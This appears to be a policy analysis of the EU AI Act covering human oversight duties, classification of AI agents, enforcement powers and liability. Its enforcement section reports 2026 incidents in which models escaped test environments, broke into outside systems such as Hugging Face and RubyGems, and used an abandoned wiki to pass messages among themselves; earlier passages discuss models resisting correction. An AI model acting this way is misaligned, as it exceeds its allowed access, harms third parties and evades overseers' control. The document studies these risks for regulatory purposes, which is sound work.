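Some critics object to the Act's conceptual basis as well as its missing duties. *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (Khutsishvili, 2025) argues that the Act borrows the vocabulary of AI safety without engaging with its basic concepts: alignment, control and corrigibility. A corrigible model doesn't try to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off. Khutsishvili, who researches AI ethics at the University of Cambridge, also objects to the Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity, arguing that nobody can reliably assign probabilities to the behaviour of general-purpose models. On this view, fixed legal categories give regulators a false sense of certainty and tie the law to an outdated picture of the technology.

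The first charge is too strong if taken literally. Recital 110 mentions both control and alignment with human intent, and Annex XI requires providers of models with systemic risk to document any alignment work on them. The Code, which Khutsishvili thinks fails to address the core problems, comes close to covering corrigibility when it lists harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals. The complaint that the Act treats risk as a purely technical property of models is also overstated, since the recital and the Code both cover autonomy, access to tools and the way a company releases a model. The rest of the criticism is still important, because the rules treat misalignment and resistance to correction as dangers for a company to weigh and don't require a model to be aligned or correctable.

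The Code's recitals suggest that a duty defined by risk can extend to methods that did not exist when legislators wrote it. Signatories accept that the Code needs "purposive interpretation" because AI develops so fast, that managing systemic risk will often require at least state-of-the-art measures, and that a company may use a different method if it achieves equal or better safety. If researchers found a dependable way to make models accept correction, the AI Office could expect signatories to adopt it without any change to the Act.

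This is a good argument for leaving the technique open, but the state of the art is a low standard if nobody yet knows how to make a capable model reliably correctable. The argument also does not explain why the law leaves the goal open. Article 14 requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system and lets engineers decide how. Legislators could have required the same of a model's developer. No developer can prove that a highly capable model will remain correctable in every circumstance, so an absolute duty would either have kept all such models off the market or become a formality. A narrower duty would avoid that problem by requiring developers to maintain and regularly test the means of shutting down every copy they run, which an inspector could check.

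## What the human oversight duty covers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk AI system, but the Act doesn't require a developer to keep its model stoppable. The Article 14 duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest. The provider must build a system that people can oversee, and under Article 26 the deployer must assign people who are able to oversee it.

### What the provider must build in

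Article 14, as published by the European Commission, requires human oversight of a high-risk system only while it is in use, so the duty doesn't cover training or testing. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the provider of a hiring tool has to consider that some recruiters won't read every file, even if the instructions tell them to.

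Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so an agent that works unattended for hours needs stronger measures than a program that scores one form at a time. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might block each rejection until a recruiter has opened the file, or might instruct the deployer to have recruiters open every file. The built-in check is much harder to skip, but the article does not require providers to prefer it.

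Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do but does not prescribe methods. The table gives examples of how a hiring agent could comply.

| What overseers must be able to do | Possible measure in a hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Error rates for different groups of applicants; an alert when rejections suddenly rise |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A reminder that recruiters tend to accept the ranking |
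| Interpret the output correctly | Reasons for each score, with the passages of the CV behind them |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A way to put a rejected applicant back on the list |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button that holds back all unsent rejections |

The duty requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The stop button is the hardest of them to design for an agent. Pausing a program that scores forms does little harm, but an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Reaching a safe state would then probably require a way to undo the agent's earlier steps.

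The clause on automation bias has a different weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of that context. A recruiter with 300 files to review by Friday may know about automation bias and still accept an AI system's ranking. An inspector could check that a warning appeared on the recruiter's screen but would struggle to tell whether it affected the decision.

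Article 14 requires people to verify individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match by the police can lead to an arrest. For all other systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they check each result.

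### What the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system in one of the Annex III areas makes or helps make decisions about them.

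The Act comes closest to imposing a duty to stop a system when a deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must then suspend it, and must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

The deployer is otherwise free to organise oversight as it likes. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per overseer. An employer that put one recruiter in charge of 10,000 applications might be failing to provide the "necessary support", but the Act contains no figure that an authority could use to judge this.

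### The right to human intervention

Under Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

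This right has applied since 2018, whether or not the AI Act would class the system as high-risk. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities do not accept such token approval as human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, if an agent ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 files, the other 380 applicants were arguably rejected automatically.

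### How the Commission classifies agents

The Act has no separate category for agents, so autonomy alone does not make an agent high-risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that designers may need to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, which the Act bans, but the oversight duty applies only if the agent's intended purpose is high-risk.

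The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how to determine that purpose. Under the draft, the purpose depends on how the provider describes the system in its instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, it counts as high-risk. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product.

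The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers mention recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. If the final guidelines keep this approach, Article 14 could cover many general-purpose agents whose makers never thought of them as hiring tools.

In the European Commission's view, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the law requires human oversight on the grounds that the system is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves completed human work, or detects deviations from past decisions for a person to review. The provider itself assesses whether the system qualifies. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically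 using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work.

Agents make this exemption harder to apply, because a company can divide one decision among several of them. One agent could extract facts from CVs, another could compare those facts with the job description, and a third could arrange the shortlist. Each task might qualify as preparatory on its own. The draft guidelines therefore treat linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

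BSA, a software industry group, objects that this would gut the Act's risk-based approach, because a component that qualifies for the exemption on its own could lose it inside a larger system. The Commission has the better argument in the case of a chain of agents that produces a shortlist, since the combined result affects the applicant. But the drafting is loose. One paragraph preserves the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable, while another, read literally, denies it to any system that is part of an agentic one, even if that system only finds duplicate files.

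### One agent, two jobs

The CERRE project objects that agents fit the Act's categories badly because their tasks keep changing. The problem is easiest to see when one company gives the same agent two jobs. Suppose a logistics company buys a general-purpose agent that went on sale in January 2028 and gives it access to the company's files, email and servers.

The company first asks the agent to sort 400 applications for a manager's job. The agent scores the applicants and lists the best 20. Annex III expressly covers analysing and filtering job applications, and the exemption does not apply because the agent is profiling people. The exemption might apply if the agent only converted the CVs to a common format, or drafted the advertisement from qualifications a recruiter had chosen. It would not apply if the agent chose them itself.

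The company must therefore tell the applicants that it is using AI, keep the logs, and assign a trained recruiter who has the authority to change the ranking. It must also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody genuinely considers the applicants who ranked below the top 20.

In March, the company puts the agent in charge of its software. The agent merges code, restarts servers and changes access rights, none of which Annex III lists. The nearest entry covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the operator must be one that a member state has identified as critical. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but systems that manage trouble tickets, predict network load or do only cybersecurity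 work do not. An agent could therefore delete a company's records or break into a supplier's network even though its intended purpose was never classed as high-risk.

Who owes which duties also depends on how the vendor markets the agent.

| Job | Marketed for any kind of office work | High-risk uses consistently excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting applicants | Vendor has provider duties; company has deployer duties | Company becomes the provider and has both sets |
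| Running software | The same, because the product as a whole is high-risk | Neither has high-risk duties |

The draft guidelines classify the product, not each use of it. If the vendor markets the agent for all purposes, a customer that only uses it to restart servers still gets a stop button and must assign an overseer, because other customers might use the agent for hiring. If the vendor excludes hiring throughout its materials, a customer that only uses the agent to run software has no right to either safeguard under Article 14.

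The logistics company is worst off if it uses the agent for hiring despite such an exclusion. Under Article 25 it becomes the provider, so it must ensure effective oversight of a product it did not build. A vendor that clearly ruled out the change does not have to hand over its documentation. In all four cases, the developer of the underlying model has the duties for models, which do not include the oversight duty in Article 14.

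### Whether overseers correct the machine

Article 14 is useful only if people who can correct a system do so. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a large experiment in which the Commission's Joint Research Centre tested some of these assumptions.

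In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and then played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers used the results to train simple AI models to predict who would make a good worker or borrower. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models ignored both and were about 85% accurate, against 91–92% for the generic ones.

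That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and neither had much influence on any single choice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals picked the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Bias in the advice still affected their decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic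 AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

The warning makes this experiment especially relevant to Article 14. The professionals knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality, which is more than many recruiters would know about their software, but this knowledge did not protect the applicants. The result is evidence against relying on awareness alone, although the warning was about discrimination rather than over-reliance. The participants relied on the AI less than was in their interest, so telling them to trust it less would not obviously have helped. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for policymakers, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

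The experiment simplified hiring. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and earned a few euros for predicting who was good at sums. Real recruiters meet the candidates and answer to an employer, but this does not necessarily make them better overseers. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

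People also have trouble with plain errors. In an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022), cited in a policy brief by Walter (2023), participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. In-Mind's research overview *Human oversight of AI* mentions some promising examples of oversight reducing risks, but reports that people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI becomes more advanced, and that they sometimes add mistakes to correct outputs. Most of this research is about judging individual outputs. Overseeing an agent is probably harder, because the overseer may have to find one bad step among hundreds.

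Regulators therefore have to decide what counts as proof that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the hiring agent has an override button. An experiment could plant 20 wrong rankings among 500 and count how many the recruiters catch. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Only the experiment would measure whether they can, but somebody would have to repeat it whenever the agent changed substantially. Walter would use human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand, a condition the Act does not contain.

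### Control as people delegate more

These experiments cover a short stretch of work, but a company may delegate a task to AI for years. Over that time, an overseer can lose the skill, the time or the authority to intervene. Engineers who stop writing software may get worse at judging it. They also have less time to review each change as the agent speeds up. If it makes 2,000 changes a day, an engineer who reviews them all in eight hours has about 14 seconds for each. Giving each change five minutes would take 21 engineers, so the company will be tempted to check a sample or have another AI do the checking. The overseer's authority also weakens as the business depends more on the agent, because each interruption becomes more disruptive.

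The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 joint statement by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, warns that individuals, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI. The advisers expect new forms of societal and strategic dependency as AI becomes embedded in government, essential services and critical infrastructure. They would let lower-risk applications progress faster, but want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

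A deployment can become difficult to reverse, as when a benefits office replaces its caseworkers with AI agents. In the first month, the office can switch the agents off and go back to the old procedure. Five years later, it can still switch them off, but doing so would stop the payments because the caseworkers have left and nobody remembers the procedure. Nobody decided to give up control. Researchers who fear that this could happen across the economy and government call it gradual disempowerment.

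A sceptic can reasonably call this speculative. Societies regulate electricity grids and banking software even though they could not switch them off, and an office can keep some experienced staff, change suppliers or withdraw a system in stages. The objection is strong against predictions about whole societies, which depend on how much people will delegate and how they will respond to early problems. It is weaker against the worry about individual overseers, because the 14 seconds follow from simple arithmetic. The comparison with electricity is also limited, because a power grid does not take over judgements that people would have to make again without it.

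The Act requires oversight to match a system's autonomy and overseers to have the necessary competence and authority, so an employer whose overseers have lost their skills is arguably breaking Article 26. But the article does not require the employer to test those skills regularly. It also lets a deployer delete logs after six months in many cases. If recruiters overrode 8% of an agent's rankings in its first year and 1% in its third, the logs showing that decline might no longer exist. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a deployer to keep a fallback that would let it stop using the system.

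The Commission can extend the oversight duty by adding high-risk uses to Annex III. Under Article 7, it must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether people can override it and how easily they can reverse the outcome. But it can add uses only within the eight areas that Annex III already lists, such as another use in employment or public benefits. Legislators would have to amend the Act to cover agents that run an ordinary company's software.

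## How the rules are enforced, and the first cases

The duties on model providers are the main part of the AI Act that the European Commission can use against a frontier developer in 2026. Its AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August. In the weeks before that date, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems, so the office had difficult cases from the start.

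### Requests for information and access to the model

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where the dialogues are not enough. The Act does not require this order, so the office can start with a formal step.

The mildest formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect an infringement. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Scientific Panel can also ask for information if a third of its members agree, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on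 artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The next step is to evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to do this in two situations, after consulting the AI Board of member states. Either the provider's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after the Scientific Panel adopts an alert by simple majority. The office can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

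The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a procedural regulation from July 2026, determines how much of the model evaluators can see. Their access can include the source code, the model's weights and the servers it runs on, up to the same level as the provider's own employees. That should be enough to test a version without the usual safeguards. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn the test questions and prepare for the next round. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object if it thinks an expert lacks independence.

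### Measures, withdrawal and fines

If the office finds a problem, the Commission can request measures under *Article 93*. It can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the EU representative. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also have the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market, or recall it from customers who already have it.

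The first measure on the list oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If a provider skipped its adversarial testing, the Commission could not use that measure to make it run the tests. It would have to evaluate the model first, fine the provider, or restrict the model. Read literally, the article sets a stricter condition for ordering a safeguard than for taking the model off the market, which needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". Recital 164, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024), describes the power to request measures more broadly. The Commission might therefore argue that the omission doesn't matter, though a provider would answer that a recital cannot create a power.

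A provider can avoid a formal request by committing to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition cases that the Commission closes without finding an infringement after companies offer remedies.

The July regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before any proceedings have begun. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement (one that looks sound on first examination) and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. Interim measures don't appear in the Act's own articles on model enforcement, so a provider could argue in court that a procedural regulation can't create them.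 The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

Fines are the last resort. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is therefore the cap only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Google's parent company Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission can impose a fine on any of four grounds:

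- infringing the Act's rules for models;
- withholding information, or supplying false or incomplete information;
- ignoring a measure the Commission requested;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the same maximum to all four kinds of infringement. The infringement must be intentional or negligent, so if an agent escapes from a test, the Commission only has to show that the company was careless.

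Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file unredacted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Commission has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings extend that limit.

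### The break-ins of 2026

Five incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became public between July and September 2026. The table draws on two articles from The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* and *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*; The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026); Soares; and Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

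| Became public | Developer | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Models broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests |
| Early September | OpenAI | In the spring, agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there |
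| September | OpenAI | In May, agents entered RubyGems, a site where programmers share software |
| 18 September | Google | A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test |

The harm to outsiders varied. RubyGems had to close to new users for four days from 12 May and remove more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. That may accurately describe what the agents were trying to do, but RubyGems volunteers and staff still had to deal with the consequences. The agents also used an almost abandoned German wiki to pass messages to one another. This did less damage, but it suggests that nobody at OpenAI was watching closely for two months.

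The Hugging Face break-in affected the debate most. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told The Next Web that "we got lucky this time" and called the episode a warning about two of the four risks in the Code of Practice, loss of control and cyber offence. The incident fits the Code's definition of loss of control only loosely, because OpenAI could presumably still shut the models down. But the models left an environment meant to contain them, which is the kind of failure the Code asks companies to prevent.

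### From the July talks to the August requests

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Foo, one official said that both companies had informed the Commission before they went public, and that the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true if the companies told the Commission and nobody told Parliament.

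The first formal requests for information followed in August. Agence Europe reported that they went to more than 30 providers. The Commission asked how companies secure their models against threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. It also pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview but did not name the recipients. She said some developers had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The absence of a request therefore did not show whether the Commission had concerns about a company.

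Sending the same questions to many companies lets officials compare the answers, which a single investigation does not. A company whose containment is much weaker than its rivals' would stand out. Christoph had recommended something similar in May, arguing that routine requests would reveal gaps before those gaps became accepted practice. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, called the requests a necessary first step but said they were not enough to enforce the Act.

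### The incident OpenAI did not report

In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The article presents the missing report as a breach of the Act, but notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The Commission has not announced a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

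A strict reading of Article 3(49) helps OpenAI, because the article defines a serious incident by a list of harms. OpenAI could argue that four days without new registrations is a nuisance and not a listed harm, though RubyGems might say that 500 malicious files on its servers were serious harm to property. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the incident falls outside the Code of Practice, which it has signed. The Code expressly covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and a break-in that forces a software site to suspend new registrations could well count as one. The Code's five-day deadline starts only when the company learns of its model's involvement, so OpenAI's deadline depends on when it found out.

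The duty to report already applied in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. Under the July regulation, the limitation period for a continuing infringement starts only when the infringement stops. The Commission might therefore argue that it can punish a failure to report that lasted beyond 2 August, but no court has tested this argument.

The Commission says OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki incident, but a spokesperson would not say when. The Next Web calls the date "the whole question", because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company disclosed it. A report filed after the press coverage would have given the AI Office little new information.

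*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that the reporting duty may not cover future incidents. This is a serious weakness in a rule meant to give early warning, because a definition based on harm leaves out near misses, which are the most useful incidents to report.

Even so, the EU imposes a duty that the United States mostly does not. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not have covered these events. OpenAI has promised a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents. Johnston objects that voluntary disclosure has limits, and the RubyGems case supports his objection, since OpenAI confirmed that incident four months after it happened.

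### The October requests and the planned proceedings

The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bot Mutiny quotes her as saying in Dublin on 14 October that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

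Virkkunen did not name any company in Dublin. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report from the same day that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The topics she listed match those of the August round, so her speeches alone do not show that the two companies received a second set of questions. The evidence for that came from press reports until December, when a Commission spokesperson confirmed that both companies had received requests and replied.

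On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the sources' claims and the Commission's response. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

| Question | Confirmed by the Commission | Known only from news reports |
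|---|---|---|
| Which companies are involved? | OpenAI and Anthropic received requests and have replied | The office found their voluntary documents insufficient |
| What does the Commission want to know? | In general: security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use | Details of the break-ins, and whether they hit any organisation in the EU |
| Will it open proceedings? | It has "only sent requests for information" and is assessing the replies | It may open them in December or January |
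| On what grounds? | None given | The incidents may show a failure to assess risks during internal research |

The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the Union market, so it matters whether any of the victims were in the EU. A European victim would also make the case easier to defend politically, but would not settle the dispute among lawyers over whether the Act covers research and testing at all.

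The July regulation allows the Commission to use all its investigative powers before opening proceedings, so it could already demand access to a model. Proceedings are the formal route to a fine. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings with a decision, and it can reopen them if a company gave misleading information or broke a binding commitment.

### Models that are not on sale, or that a company replaces

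The Commission's strongest power over a model is to withdraw it from the market, which does little if the model hasn't been released. Suppose an unreleased model breaks into a hospital's network during a test. The Commission could try to keep the model off the EU market, but the company could comply and still use it in its own laboratory, where the accident happened. The measures in Article 93 that restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its availability to others, and none clearly stops a developer from running it.

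A requirement to reduce the risk would be more useful, because it could apply to how the company tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has dealt with the safety problem. Such limits would directly address the cause of these incidents. But the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and show a systemic risk, and the company could contest whether the Act applied to the model.

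Pandit's other concern is that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and moved to another. The Commission partly addresses this by treating everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so renaming a model or training it a little further would not get it out of an investigation. But a model from a new pre-training run would count as a new one, and a restriction on its predecessor would not carry over, even if the company tested both in the same leaky environment.

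Fines avoid this problem because they apply to the provider's conduct, so retiring a model doesn't erase an earlier failure to assess its risks. Pandit also suggests checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. Checking those promises looks like the better approach for break-ins, because the most important faults are in the company's procedures and remain after any one model is retired.

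Enforcement is also difficult for models whose weights anyone can download. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which was billed as the largest open-weight model in the world, according to The Next Web. The Commission could ask Moonshot to stop offering such a model in Europe, but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

### Staff, access and time

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández reports for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two figures probably count slightly different groups, but both are small. If more than 30 providers answered the August requests, the unit would have roughly one company per person to handle, in addition to evaluating models and reading Model Reports.

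Five members of the European Parliament, from different political groups, warned the Commission in May that the office's resources were too small for its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than the entire office had. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office. But hiring will take time, and the people it needs can earn far more at the companies they would supervise. The office can also appoint outside experts, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

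Access has been slow even when a company was willing to talk. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. The Commission could not yet compel access at that time. Since August, a refusal has been punishable in itself, as Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, pointed out. A company that wants to keep officials away from an unreleased model must now argue that the Act doesn't apply to it, which is riskier than ignoring a request was before.

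Enforcement may also take longer than the models stay on sale. More than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still reading the companies' replies. If it opened proceedings in January 2027 and decided a year later, OpenAI would by then have had to update the reports on its most capable models about three times under the Code's six-month rule, and the models in the case might no longer be on sale. An appeal would prolong the case further.

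A year may be optimistic. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission also supervises the largest companies directly. Christoph writes that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He adds that companies still changed their behaviour once the Commission asked questions and published preliminary findings. The team behind those cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law.

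The Commission faces political pressure from both sides. Several European bodies, including the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, have called for strong enforcement, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). But most of the companies concerned are American, and President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission may hesitate to impose a fine even if it has good legal grounds.

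### Whether the powers are enough

When asked in September about calls from AI companies to slow development, a European Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

Benifei told Soares that the AI Office can get access to models, run independent evaluations, require safeguards and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models. He said it needs political backing, resources and expertise from the Commission "to act immediately". He wants clearer rules that discourage irresponsible companies, with fines large enough to deter them, but he does not want to ban research.

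Much of the evidence supports him. The July regulation gives evaluators about as much access as they could reasonably ask for, interim measures could be fast, and the low staffing is a budget decision that the EU can reverse without amending the Act. If the office had 200 people and used its powers promptly, several of the weaknesses above would be less serious. But Benifei refers to models "placed on the EU market", and more staff would not give the Commission more power over a model that a company keeps to itself. His call for clearer rules suggests that he sees this too.

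Binding commitments may be the most practical option for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell models in Europe and say they want to prevent further break-ins. They could commit to isolating their test environments, letting outsiders check the isolation and reporting every escape, including harmless ones. Because the companies would be volunteering, the Commission would not first have to win the argument about research and testing. It would have to word the commitments to cover future models and settle what happens if a company breaks them. Under Article 101, the Commission must take commitments into account when it sets a fine, but breaking one is not among the four grounds for imposing a fine.

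## What other European law adds

A fine under the AI Act punishes a developer but does not compensate the people or companies its model has harmed. Brando Benifei made this point in an October interview reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Other European laws deal with compensation, hacking, large online services and human rights. They matter here if they cover a powerful model that the Act misses or make its developer more careful before the model causes harm.

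### Liability for defective products

The revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. As a directive, it takes effect through national laws, which member states have to pass by the same date.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A model inside another company's agent is arguably a component. If a defect in the model makes the agent harmful, the victim can sue both companies and recover the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or authorised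 representative.

Liability is strict, so the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that it never told its agent to break into anything.

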